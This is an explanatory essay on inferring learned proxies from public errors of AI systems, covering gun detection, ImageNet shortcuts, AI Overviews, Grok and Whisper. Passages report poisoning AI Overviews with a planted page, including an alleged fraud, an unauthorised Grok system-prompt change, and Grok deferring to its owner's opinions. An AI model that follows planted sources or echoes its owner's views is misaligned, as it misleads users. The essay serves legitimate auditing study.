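# What the public errors of deployed AI systems reveal about the proxies they learned

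## What an error can show about what a system learned

Most AI systems now in public use learned their task from examples or from a reward, and nobody wrote down the rule they ended up with. When one of them makes an absurd mistake in public, people usually infer that it learned something that tends to accompany what its makers had in mind, rather than the thing itself. This inference is much stronger in some cases than in others.

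On 20 October 2025, an AI gun detector raised an alert about Taki Allen, a student who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a ride home from football practice. The detector, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches school security camera footage for objects that resemble firearms. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it within two minutes, but the principal reported it to a school police officer eleven minutes later, and the first officer arrived at 7:23 p.m. Allen and three other students have since sued. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that their complaint alleges that officers drew guns and handcuffed them, and that the software had put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent.

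After software mistakenly reported a gun in a picture of a student holding a bag of chips, investigators and the company gave different explanations. The system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", according to a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. The report attributed the error to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson attributed it to the lighting on the bag. All of these features were in the same picture, so the picture alone cannot show which of them mattered, or whether the software had learned nothing about guns except some glint or outline they share with snack packaging.

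A *misfire* is an error like this one, which people outside the developer noticed and made public. The *intended target* is what the system was meant to recognise, predict or provide, here a firearm. A *proxy* is a feature or measure that the system relies on because it correlated with the intended target in training. A *cue* is a concrete feature of the input that may drive the output, such as grass in a photo or a hand held near the hip. Calling a cue a proxy adds the claim that the system learned to rely on it.

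People can also disagree about what a system is meant to detect. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed at Kenwood because it found a possible threat and passed it to a person for review. The alert was an error if the target was a gun, but arguably not if the target was any object somebody should look at. The same ambiguity affects the lawsuit's claim that more than 99 percent of the alerts in the county's schools were false. As Matthews points out, the inspector general actually found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school system required a call to the police, and some of the others concerned replica weapons or objects that did deserve a closer look.

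### How training produces proxies

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the running example of a classifier that must sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its answers match the photographs' labels more often, but nothing in the procedure requires those answers to depend on the bird. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the classifier can match the labels by relying on the background, or on any other feature that predicts them.

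Suppose, for illustration, that the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 training photos. A rule that uses only the background then gets 95 percent of them right. Suppose also that many of the birds are small or blurred, so a rule that uses only the bird gets 90 percent. Training will favour the background, and a large enough network can memorise the 50 exceptions and reach a perfect score without learning much about birds. The survey reports earlier research showing that models take up the accompanying feature when the relevant one is noisier, and that very large models are more prone to this because they can memorise the examples that don't fit.

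Learning from a reward has the same weakness. A recommender rewarded for clicks gets the same reward for a useful suggestion as for one that is merely clickable.

The correlation may exist in the world, since waterbirds do live near water, or it may come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Researchers call both kinds *spurious correlations*, and they call it a *shortcut* when a model bases its decisions on one. They often cite the horse Clever Hans as an early example. Hans seemed to understand human language, but he was responding to his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see a face.

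Ordinary inputs don't reveal which rule the system learned. Test photos from the same source have the same backgrounds, so the background rule scores about 95 percent on them too, and a developer who watches only the score has no reason to worry. The two rules give different answers for a duck in a meadow or a sparrow on a beach. Errors are interesting because a deployed system receives unusual inputs that its test set never contained.

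In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) deliberately searched for spurious features in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs widely used to teach image classifiers to name a thousand kinds of object. For each class, they split the classifier's internal activity into components and picked out those that responded mainly to something other than the object. Checking one class took a person about 45 seconds, and the whole set took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 suspect features remained across 233 classes.

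They then searched a separate collection of nine million photographs for pictures that showed the accompanying feature without the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders with no birds "hummingbird". Classifiers also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". In two of the feeder pictures, bees were sitting on the feeder. The classifiers still labelled these pictures "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the thousand classes.

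Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* when it alone is enough to trigger the label. For example, a classifier should answer "hummingbird" only for photos that contain a hummingbird, but it gives that answer for photos that contain a hummingbird or a feeder. The ordinary test set has no class for empty feeders, so these errors barely lower accuracy on it, and the researchers conclude that people will probably notice errors of this kind only after deployment. Errors are easier to detect when two classes in the test set share a feature. Water jets appear in more training photos of fireboats than of fountains, so the classifiers label many fountains as fireboats, which lowers accuracy on a test set that includes fountains.

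These classifiers date from 2022, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study's benchmark contains 75 photos for each of 100 features, and the team included a photo only if at least two of four classifiers had already misread it. This is a form of *selection*, the process by which some errors get noticed, shared and recorded and others do not. The photos show that such errors exist and can be used to compare classifiers. They can't be used to estimate what share of all feeder photos classifiers misread, because the study lacks the *denominator*, the number of occasions on which the error could have occurred.

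### How far one error moves the odds

A *rival explanation* is another cause that would have produced the same misfire. How much an error favours the proxy over a rival follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the system relies on the proxy divided by the probability that the rival is true, before anyone saw the error. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the error if the system relies on the proxy, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The formula does not include how strange the error looks.

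In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, someone points a bird-naming app at an empty garden feeder, and the app answers "hummingbird". One explanation is that the app uses the feeder as a proxy for the bird. Another is that the app cannot answer "no bird", so it names the most common garden bird in the area, which happens to be a hummingbird. Someone who knows such apps initially thinks the second explanation is four times as likely, so the prior odds of the first are 1 to 4, or 0.25. An app that relies on feeders would give this answer to an empty feeder 60 percent of the time, and one that defaults to the most common bird would do so 50 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, and the posterior odds are 0.30. If these are the only two possible explanations, the error raises the probability that the app relies on feeders from 20 percent to about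 23 percent.

The error still feels decisive because people easily mistake strong evidence that something is wrong for strong evidence of what is wrong. An app with neither fault might make this error once in 10,000 photos, and the likelihood ratio for the proxy over that possibility is 6,000. The error therefore makes it almost certain that something is wrong with the app, but provides almost no evidence about which fault it has.

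Now a sparrow lands on the feeder and the app says "hummingbird" again. If the app relies on feeders, this error was 60 percent likely, as before. If its only fault is the missing "no bird" answer, the chance of this error is perhaps 5 percent, because there is now a bird to identify. The ratio is 12, so the odds that the app relies on feeders rise from 0.30 to 3.6, which is a probability of 78 percent. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that, under either explanation, the first answer doesn't change the probability of the second.) The sparrow photo is much stronger evidence than the photo of the empty feeder, though it would make a less interesting post. Like the bees in the ImageNet study, it helps distinguish the two explanations.

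### Occurrence, dependence and training

Saying that a system "learned a proxy" can mean that its errors occur where a cue is present, that its output depends on the cue, or that training produced that dependence. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence, but people discussing these errors in public move from one to the next without saying so.

The claim that errors occur where the cue is present is about a pattern. A collection of false alarms in which people hold something near the hip would support it, provided that false alarms are rarer when people don't. But a hand near the hip also tends to come with a half-hidden object, a dark pocket behind it and a person in motion. Any of these could be causing the false alarms, so the first cue that comes to mind may be wrong. Researchers have run experiments on how often people guess the right cue.

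To show that the output depends on the cue, an investigator has to change the cue and observe the output. A *controlled audit* is a test in which the investigator chooses the inputs, varies them by plan and compares the outputs. Its most precise method is the *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ in one relevant fact and in nothing else that matters. For the Kenwood alert, the investigator would film the same student on the same bench in the same light, first with the bag at the hip and then with it on an open palm. A second test would keep the hand still and swap the shiny bag for a matt one. The results would support the inspector general's account if the alert changes with the hand, and the company's if it changes with the shine.

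An investigator with access to the model can also change the cue's influence by altering the model itself. Neuhaus and colleagues removed whatever the suspect components added to the score of their class. Then they measured how often a genuine photo of the object outscored a photo with only the accompanying feature, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the classifier in which they had found the features, the figure rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The output therefore depended partly on those components, though the remaining gap to 1 suggests that they did not account for all of the cue's influence.

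Showing that training caused the dependence usually takes *inside evidence* (training data, reward signals, usage logs or a model's internal states), which outsiders usually don't have. In this case they can examine the training data, because ImageNet is public. Feeders are clearly visible in about 15 percent of the hummingbird training photos and partly visible in another 15 percent, and they appear in no other class. Classifiers with quite different designs make the same mistakes after training on the same photos, which suggests that the photos are the cause. One design scored 0.803 on the measure above when trained on the standard ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a much larger version, in which feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes. This is good but imperfect evidence, because the larger collection differs in many other ways, and "flagpole" stayed badly affected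 even though "flag" was now a class.

A deployed product's output often depends on a feature for reasons other than training, such as a written instruction, a filter or a fixed rule that a developer added. Omnilert's gun-detection software, for example, sends an alert onward only when its estimate reaches a threshold that somebody chose. The company's monitoring discarded 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. That could mean that the software learned a poor proxy for guns, but it could equally mean that somebody set the threshold low because missing a gun is much worse than checking a harmless object.

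### What users find, and what a single example is worth

Outsiders seldom run controlled audits, and much of what the public knows about the faults of deployed systems began with people who were just using them. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase, which they coined, for the ways ordinary users detect, understand or interrogate problematic machine behaviour in daily use. They argue that users find problems that formal audits miss, even when the users know nothing about the algorithm.

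Shen and colleagues take their best example from earlier interviews with industry teams. One team had spent many months working to remove gender and racial bias from an image captioner. After release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues "churches". Nobody on the team had thought to check for this. Shen and colleagues say such gaps occur because auditors lack the background of the people who will use the system, and because some failures arise only in settings that nobody foresaw.

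Users test for errors as well as complaining about them. One engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, including Lebanon. Others tried more countries and found the same error for some of them. Together, these strangers had publicly built something close to a series of minimal pairs. Users did something similar with Twitter's photo cropping in 2020.

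The claim that users find what audits miss is now common in the field. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) presents it as the basis for company bug bounties and public red-teaming, and adds that no fixed pool of auditors can cover all possible inputs to generative systems. The original evidence for the claim is narrower than its popularity suggests. Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases they already knew, searched news and social media for more, and ended with fifteen. These cases show that users sometimes catch what experts missed, but not how often, because a fault that an internal audit caught before release never becomes a news story.

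Public attention to an alleged error is also a poor guide to whether the error has been proven. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that declined to buy advertising. The accusation led to almost 700 lawsuits and a great deal of press, but the case failed for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on Booking.com were right that giving the lowest mark in every category still produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10, but hardly anyone outside the site noticed.

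Sceptics object that single examples prove nothing. Their best argument comes from cognitive science, which distinguishes *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what shows on a given occasion. A child may fail a test of what other people believe because she did not understand the wording. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the point to language models, whose answers can depend on the format of the prompt or on limits to the output, and concludes that one failed test does not prove a capacity absent. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) criticises a double standard in which researchers readily say that a model's success may not reflect competence but rarely say the same of its failures. The criticism had good grounds, because adding "think step by step" to a prompt was enough to make models of that time succeed on whole categories of problems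 that they otherwise failed, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.

The argument works well against the claim that a system cannot do something. It has less force against the claim that something other than the target drove a particular answer, because a system that can recognize a hummingbird may still base its answer on a feeder. Taken literally, "nothing" is also too strong. The Booking.com guests needed only one or two tries, because they chose the inputs themselves and hardly any other explanation predicts a score of 2.5 from all the lowest marks. Most public errors are weak evidence because nobody chose the input and several causes fit.

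*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) takes a middle view. It warns against relying on single examples to judge what a model can do, but allows that they can illustrate a phenomenon or start a deeper investigation. Several of the fifteen cases led to such investigations. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who needed face-analysis software for an engineering project, found that it did not detect her face unless she put on a white mask. She then measured how accurate commercial gender classifiers were for people of different genders and skin tones.

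## Checking that the error happened and which part of the system made it

Before interpreting an error, an investigator should confirm that the system made it and then find out which part of the system was responsible, because an error reveals something about a learned proxy only if a learned part produced it. Search and ranking systems combine learned models with web pages, written instructions and ordinary database entries, and any of these can produce an absurd result.

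### Authenticating an error

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from web pages, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared screenshots in which the summaries recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post of 30 May 2024, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, admitted that some of the odd answers were real but wrote that a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. The Quartz article that reported her denial also presented as real an answer suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

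Neither Google's word nor a screenshot settles whether an error happened. Google had an interest in calling screenshots fake, and anyone can change the text of a page in their own browser before capturing the screen. Reid advised people to run the search themselves. That is a good test as long as the system has not changed, but Google had already made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts. It also showed Overviews less often. Fortune (2024) cited an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that their share of search results had fallen from 84 to 15 percent, though Google disputed the figures. Someone who repeated a query after these changes might not see the error even if it had been real.

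One attempt is not enough in any case. The New York Times reported, in an article reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), that the same query can get a correct answer and a wrong one seconds apart. If an error appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then

chance of missing it in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An error that appears in 5 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

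Each run also has to match the original. A useful record of an error contains the exact input, the date and time, the product version, the type and state of the account, and the user's location. The wording of the input matters. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries and got an Overview for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions but 9.5 percent of the others, so somebody who retypes a viral question as a few keywords will probably see no Overview. The team ran every query in a fresh browser with no history or cookies. It limited its conclusions to the United States because all the queries came from a single location in Virginia.

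An archived copy helps when the system has changed, especially if the person making the claim could not have edited it. *Grok* (Willison, 2025) is a good example. Simon Willison, a programmer, had heard that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. He bought a subscription, asked which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and reproduced the behaviour on his first try. He then published the exact prompt, the account type, a video, a link to the conversation on Grok's own site and the list of searches it had run. He also reported that when another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead. Four days later xAI announced that it had changed Grok's instructions, so anyone who tried the prompt after that was testing a different system.

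### Five places an error can come from

The *learned weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieved documents* are pages the system fetches while preparing an answer. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's message. A *hand-written rule* is a filter, formula or threshold somebody programmed. A *human edit* is a change somebody made to a record, label or setting.

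| Source of the error | Sign that points to it | Check that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | The error survives rewording and matches no document or instruction | Run the model without search and without a system prompt, and see whether the error remains |
| Retrieved documents | The answer repeats a claim from an identifiable page, often an obscure one | Open the cited pages, then repeat the question with search switched off or with the page removed |
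| System prompt | Behaviour changes suddenly across unrelated topics | Put the same questions to the same model under the old and new prompts |
| Hand-written rule | Everything with a certain word, label or score gets the same treatment, whatever its meaning | Change the word or label and keep the content; read any published criteria |
| Human edit | A large batch of items changes at once, and later changes back | Compare records from before and after; look for edit logs and staff accounts |

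These sources often act together. Someone may edit a label that a rule then uses, or the weights may determine how a model follows an instruction. It helps to ask which single changes would each have prevented the error. Outsiders can make some of these changes, such as switching off search, but for others they have to rely on what the company reports.

### AI Overviews and the joke about glue

The advice to put glue on pizza came from a joke on the discussion site Reddit. According to Google, the advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Reid called the second case a "data void". Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discusses the question.

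Both answers repeated something a person had written as a joke, so the language model didn't invent them. Retrieval explains where the advice came from, but not why the system chose those pages. A search engine can't measure trustworthiness directly, so it has to rely on signals that usually accompany it, such as a close match with the query or a popular site. A ranker that learned to rely on these signals has learned a proxy, and a retrieval error can still reveal what it treats as relevance or authority.

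The glue answer reveals more about the ranker than the rocks answer does. Even an excellent ranker would have found little except satire on eating rocks, so that answer was likely regardless of what the ranker had learned. The main fault was showing an Overview at all. A data void explains the glue answer much less well, because the web is full of serious advice on making pizza. The system used a joke even though better pages were available, which suggests that it gave too much weight to forum posts or to how closely the joke matched the question. Outsiders can't tell which, or whether training or a programmer set that weight.

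An experiment with a planted page gives firmer evidence. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing an invented championship in South Dakota. According to the Miami Herald article, Google ranked him first a day later and mentioned his victory. Germain knew his post was the only source for the championship, so Google's answer must have depended on it. But he had also created a data void, where no other pages competed with his, so a harder test would put a false page in competition with several good ones. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) covers an FBI allegation that an Oregon man exploited the same weakness, using manipulated Overviews to pass as an American football player and defraud dozens of women of $1.3 million.

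Some Overviews are wrong even though the system found the right page. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma as an inductee, but said there was no record of his induction. The language model seems to have misread its source. However, Oumi, the AI startup that found such errors for the Times, cautions that outsiders don't know exactly what text Google gives the model. If the model received only an excerpt without Ma's name, the error happened before the model wrote anything.

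These examples don't show how often Overviews are wrong. Google's post reported fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries with an Overview, but that rate covers harmful or obscene content, not ordinary falsehoods. Oumi tested Overviews on 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a public benchmark, and found them 85 percent accurate in October 2025 and 91 percent accurate in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three percentage points of the same result on a corrected version, which answers the objection about mistakes but not the one about real searches.

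The Overviews do much worse on longer questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested them in September 2026 on 3,611 health questions for which physicians had written marking schemes. The Overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent of those for completeness. Where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent of the Overviews contained it. Another language model marked the answers, though it agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

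The audits also measured whether the cited pages support what an Overview states, and the results vary widely. Xu and colleagues found that the sources failed to support 11.0 percent of claims. The figure was about a third in Oumi's test and, for cited statements in the health study, roughly 43 percent. Different questions and checking software probably account for much of the gap. Accuracy and support can also move in opposite directions. Oumi found that the share of correct answers whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 percent between October and February. A user who checks an Overview by opening its links may therefore doubt a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because the links look respectable.

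These audits provide evidence about source selection that a viral screenshot cannot. In the health study, the Overviews cited only 44.4 percent of the pages among Google's top five ordinary results, and they favoured commercial health publishers over academic and government sites. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the cited domains were missing from the first page of ordinary results, although the cited domains were on average more credible than those results. The findings on quality differ, perhaps because one study covered only health and the two scored credibility differently. Both studies show that the Overviews select sources differently from Google's ordinary ranking, so an error in an Overview is weak evidence about that ranking.

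### Amazon's missing sales ranks

In April 2009 many books with gay and lesbian themes, including James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, lost their sales ranks on Amazon, which could remove them from bestseller lists and the main search. Authors and readers accused the company of censorship, and a hacker claimed to have caused the problem. Willison (2009), who later tested Grok carefully, at first thought the hacker's claim looked legitimate.

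Amazon's explanation changed within a day. On Sunday 12 April a spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Washington Times (2009), that there had been a "glitch". On Monday the company called it a "cataloging error". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon expands on book glitch*, the error affected 57,310 books in several broad categories, including health, reproductive medicine and erotica.

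The best-known details of the error are less certain than that statement. Adweek summarised an interview in which an unnamed Amazon worker blamed a colleague in France for filling out a field incorrectly. A former employee said the colleague had confused "adult", Amazon's term for pornography, with categories such as "erotic" and "sexuality", using an editing tool that changed every Amazon site at once. Gizmodo's *Amazon Employee Blames the French For The AmazonFail Glitch* noted that Amazon would not confirm the unnamed worker's account.

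The edit mattered because Amazon already had a rule excluding "adult" material from some searches and bestseller lists. Amazon described the rule in a reply to the author Mark Probst, who had asked before the uproar why his novel had lost its rank. The Kenyon Review's *Amazon* (2009) reprinted the reply. If somebody marks thousands of books as adult, the rule removes them all from those searches and lists, even if no part of the system has learned anything about gay people or sex.

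The pattern of affected books fits this explanation. A Los Angeles Times blog pointed out that *Unfriendly Fire*, an empirical study, had lost its rank because it was labelled "adult", while *American Psycho*, a novel about a sadistic murderer, still had its rank. A filter that had learned to recognise explicit text would be unlikely to flag the study but not the novel, but an error in category labels could easily produce that result.

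The AI Incident Database's *Incident 15* lists the case as alleged harm from an AI system that Amazon developed and deployed, but the available evidence points to a human error combined with a hand-written rule. A mistake made in April can't explain the earlier losses of rank, though. The author Craig Seymour said that his gay memoir lost its rank in February and regained it nearly four weeks later, and other authors reported similar losses that month. Somebody or something had already labelled individual books by then. If it was a trained classifier, it could have learned a bad proxy for "adult", but no public evidence shows that Amazon used one.

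A later audit of Amazon found clearer evidence of a rule. Citizen Lab (2024), a research group that studies censorship, tested which products Amazon would ship to different countries and identified three major blocklists. The restricted products included Nietzsche's *The Gay Science*, books about breast cancer and "rainbow" Mentos. These have little in common except words that a censor might search for, which suggests simple keyword matching. Amazon's messages to customers were unreliable evidence of the cause, since some described a restricted product as temporarily out of stock.

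### Twitter Trends and #occupywallstreet

Twitter Trends listed the ten terms that were supposedly being discussed most vigorously at a given moment. During the Occupy Wall Street protests in the autumn of 2011, #occupywallstreet did not appear on the list even in New York, and some supporters concluded that Twitter was suppressing the term. In *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie pointed out that these supporters were assuming Trends would otherwise measure public discussion accurately.

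Twitter had explained in December 2010, after a similar complaint about #wikileaks, that Trends picked out terms whose use was suddenly accelerating, not the terms people used most. The algorithm gave more weight to terms that spread across separate groups of users than to those circulating within one closely connected group, and it factored in whether tweets were original or mostly copies of the same post. A term that had trended before had to clear a higher threshold to trend again.

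Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a protest hashtag 40,000 times an hour all week, while hourly mentions of a television finale rise from 100 to 4,000. The hashtag is still ten times as common, but its growth factor is 1 and the finale's is 40. A list that ranks topics by growth will put the finale above the hashtag. A protest movement that gains supporters steadily, and whose supporters mostly follow one another, scores low on both growth and spread.

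Gillespie lists censorship as only one of seven possible reasons for the hashtag's absence. The hashtag might have been less popular than supporters believed, or popular but steady. It might have surged in a way that the algorithm did not measure. Ordinary pop culture could have crowded it out, as could topics that marketers or pranksters had pushed onto the list. It might also have failed to trend because it had not trended already, since appearing on the list brings a term more attention. Any of these would produce the same result, and Gillespie concludes that outsiders could not know for certain which was responsible, because Twitter kept the full criteria and much of the data private.

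A comparison from Boston narrows the possibilities a little. The plain phrase "Occupy Boston" had trended, while #OccupyBoston had not. Student Activism (2011), a blog, offered the educated guess that journalists, local residents and curious outsiders used the phrase, whereas the hashtag stayed mostly within the movement. A censor who wanted to hide the protest would have had little reason to leave the phrase on the trending list. The two terms are close to a minimal pair, although nobody arranged the comparison.

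If this account is right, sudden growth across groups served as a proxy for public importance, but Twitter's engineers had chosen that measure and described it publicly. The missing hashtag was an error to people who expected trends to measure importance, though it may not have been one by Twitter's own definition of a trend. Anyone studying a designed proxy like this should start with the published criteria, since there may be no training data to examine.

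### Grok in 2025

Grok made several kinds of error in 2025, probably from different sources. On 14 May, the version that answers posts on X (formerly Twitter) began discussing "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that one user had only asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within hours. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The sudden start and the irrelevance of the replies both fit that explanation, and a learned association would not normally appear overnight. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about what Grok learned in training.

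Grok's posts of 8 July, in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", are harder to assign to one source. xAI blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. The company said it ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time, to find the lines responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that those lines told Grok to be blunt even if that offended people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

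Removing instructions one at a time is the right way to test them, but xAI announced its conclusion without stating how often the behaviour occurred with and without each line. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another plausible cause, a line xAI had openly added a few days earlier that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. None of the lines that xAI quoted mentions Hitler, so that content had to come from the surrounding posts or from what the model had learned. Perhaps the model had learned to associate a blunt, irreverent tone with extremist opinions. Someone could test this by giving the same lines to several other models, in threads with and without extremist posts.

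According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper tested the prompts from outside xAI by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By the version of 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025), so the prompts had a strong effect but not always the one Musk wanted. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. If the underlying model stayed the same between runs, the prompts must have caused the shifts.

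Grok's searches for Musk's opinions are the best candidate for a learned behavior. Neither the system prompt that Grok printed for Willison nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. When Willison then changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran a range of searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder reported that Grok didn't refer to Musk when asked about the best type of mango either. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its owner and Musk as the owner of xAI. If so, Grok used Musk's view as a proxy for the opinion the user had asked for.

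The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Willison published one run of each wording, and Grok's behaviour varies between runs. If Grok searched for Musk half the time regardless of wording, a result like his would still occur by chance one time in four. When the news agency AFP asked, Grok replied that it had no instructions to consult Musk, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. But a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, and so is the prompt Grok printed for Willison, for the same reason.

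On 15 July xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI also described a separate retrieval error: when users asked for Grok's surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The company addressed both problems by changing the system prompt, including adding a line that told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. This doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problems, because a new instruction can also suppress behavior learned in training.

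## From one odd caption or recommendation to a list of possible causes

Once an investigator knows that an error happened and that a learned part of the system probably produced it, the next step is to list every plausible cause and, for each one, predict how the system would respond to untried inputs if that cause were correct. People often stop after thinking of one cause that fits the error, but the fit is little evidence for that cause because they came up with it to explain the error.

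Listing the possible causes of an odd output tends to work well for captions and transcripts, because anyone can look at a photograph and agree that it contains no sheep. It often works poorly for recommendations, because a shopper who gets a silly offer can't see what the shop hoped to achieve with it.

### Sheep on empty hills

In March 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, posted photographs of green hillsides in which Microsoft's Azure image-recognition service had reported sheep. The hillsides had no sheep on them, and Shane had enlarged the first picture to check every speck. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), the Nautilus reprint of her post, adds that the service reported sheep in every landscape of this type it received.

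Shane's explanation was that the training photos contained many sheep in fields, so the service had learned to apply the word "sheep" to treeless, grassy landscapes. Several other explanations fit the empty hills just as well. The service might report sheep far too readily, whatever the picture shows. (Azure had a similar reputation for reporting giraffes, and Shane mentions a rumour that its training data contained too many of them.) It might confuse sheep with pale rocks, which Shane's search for overlooked animals would not have ruled out. Or the part that writes the caption might tend to add sheep to any description of a green hillside.

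Shane also collected pictures of sheep in unusual places. Captioning software labelled sheep indoors as cats, and sheep on leashes or in someone's arms as dogs. It labelled goats in trees as birds, or possibly giraffes. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Empty green hill | Sheep in a kitchen | Empty kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings serve as a cue for the animal | Sheep | An animal common in kitchens, such as a cat | Perhaps a cat |
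| The system reports sheep too readily | Sheep | Sheep | Sheep |
| The system confuses sheep with pale objects | Sheep, if there are pale rocks | Sheep, or a pale object | No animal, unless something pale is in view |
| The caption writer finishes stock phrases | Sheep in the caption but not in the separate list of tags | Wrong caption, correct tags | Perhaps a cat in the caption, but not in the tags |

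The errors on empty hills aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, though Azure's tags also listed sheep, which counts against the stock-phrase explanation. The misnamed sheep alone would suggest only that the software is bad at recognising sheep. The two errors together are more informative. A system with too low a threshold for reporting sheep will report many that aren't there but rarely miss a real one, and too high a threshold will have the opposite effect. Neither fault produces both errors, but reliance on the surroundings does.

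The wrong labels are evidence too, because they changed with the place and usually named an animal that people photograph there. If the software were only poor at recognising sheep, it should confuse them with similar-looking animals wherever they are.

This argument has a gap, because the two kinds of error came at least partly from different software. Azure labelled the empty hills, but Shane mostly used another captioner, NeuralTalk2, for the Twitter thread of odd examples. If Azure reports sheep too readily and NeuralTalk2 recognises them poorly, the same errors could appear without either system relying on scenery. Running both sets of pictures through both systems would show whether this is the explanation. Pictures of kitchens with no animals in them, which do not appear in Shane's post, would also help. If a captioner reports a cat in one of them, it does not need fur in the picture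 to do so.

One of the odd examples doesn't fit the simplest version of Shane's explanation. When somebody painted sheep orange, the software labelled them as flowers, so colour matters as well as place. Shane's fuller account, in which the software combines patches of fur-like texture with their surroundings, allows for this. It is therefore safer to conclude that the surroundings influence the label than that the system treats grass as sheep.

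### What Whisper writes when nobody is speaking

Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, often produces text from recordings that contain no speech, and one of the most common results is "thanks for watching". Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* by running the large-v3 version on 301,317 sound files. Most came from public collections of recorded sounds, from which the team removed all music and every file tagged for speech, voices or singing. They then added 9,301 files of artificial noise and silence.

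Whisper produced words or numbers for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3 percent. "Thank you" accounted for 24.76 percent of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for 10.32 percent (about 12,500 files). The ten most common outputs made up half the total. "Subtitles by the amara org community" accounted for 0.46 percent. Amara is a website where volunteers write subtitles for videos.

"Thanks for watching" has at least four possible explanations. Some recordings might contain speech that the tags missed. Whisper might mistake certain noises for those words. It might output common English phrases when there is nothing to transcribe. Or it might have learned the phrase from video subtitles in its training data, the explanation Barański and colleagues favour.

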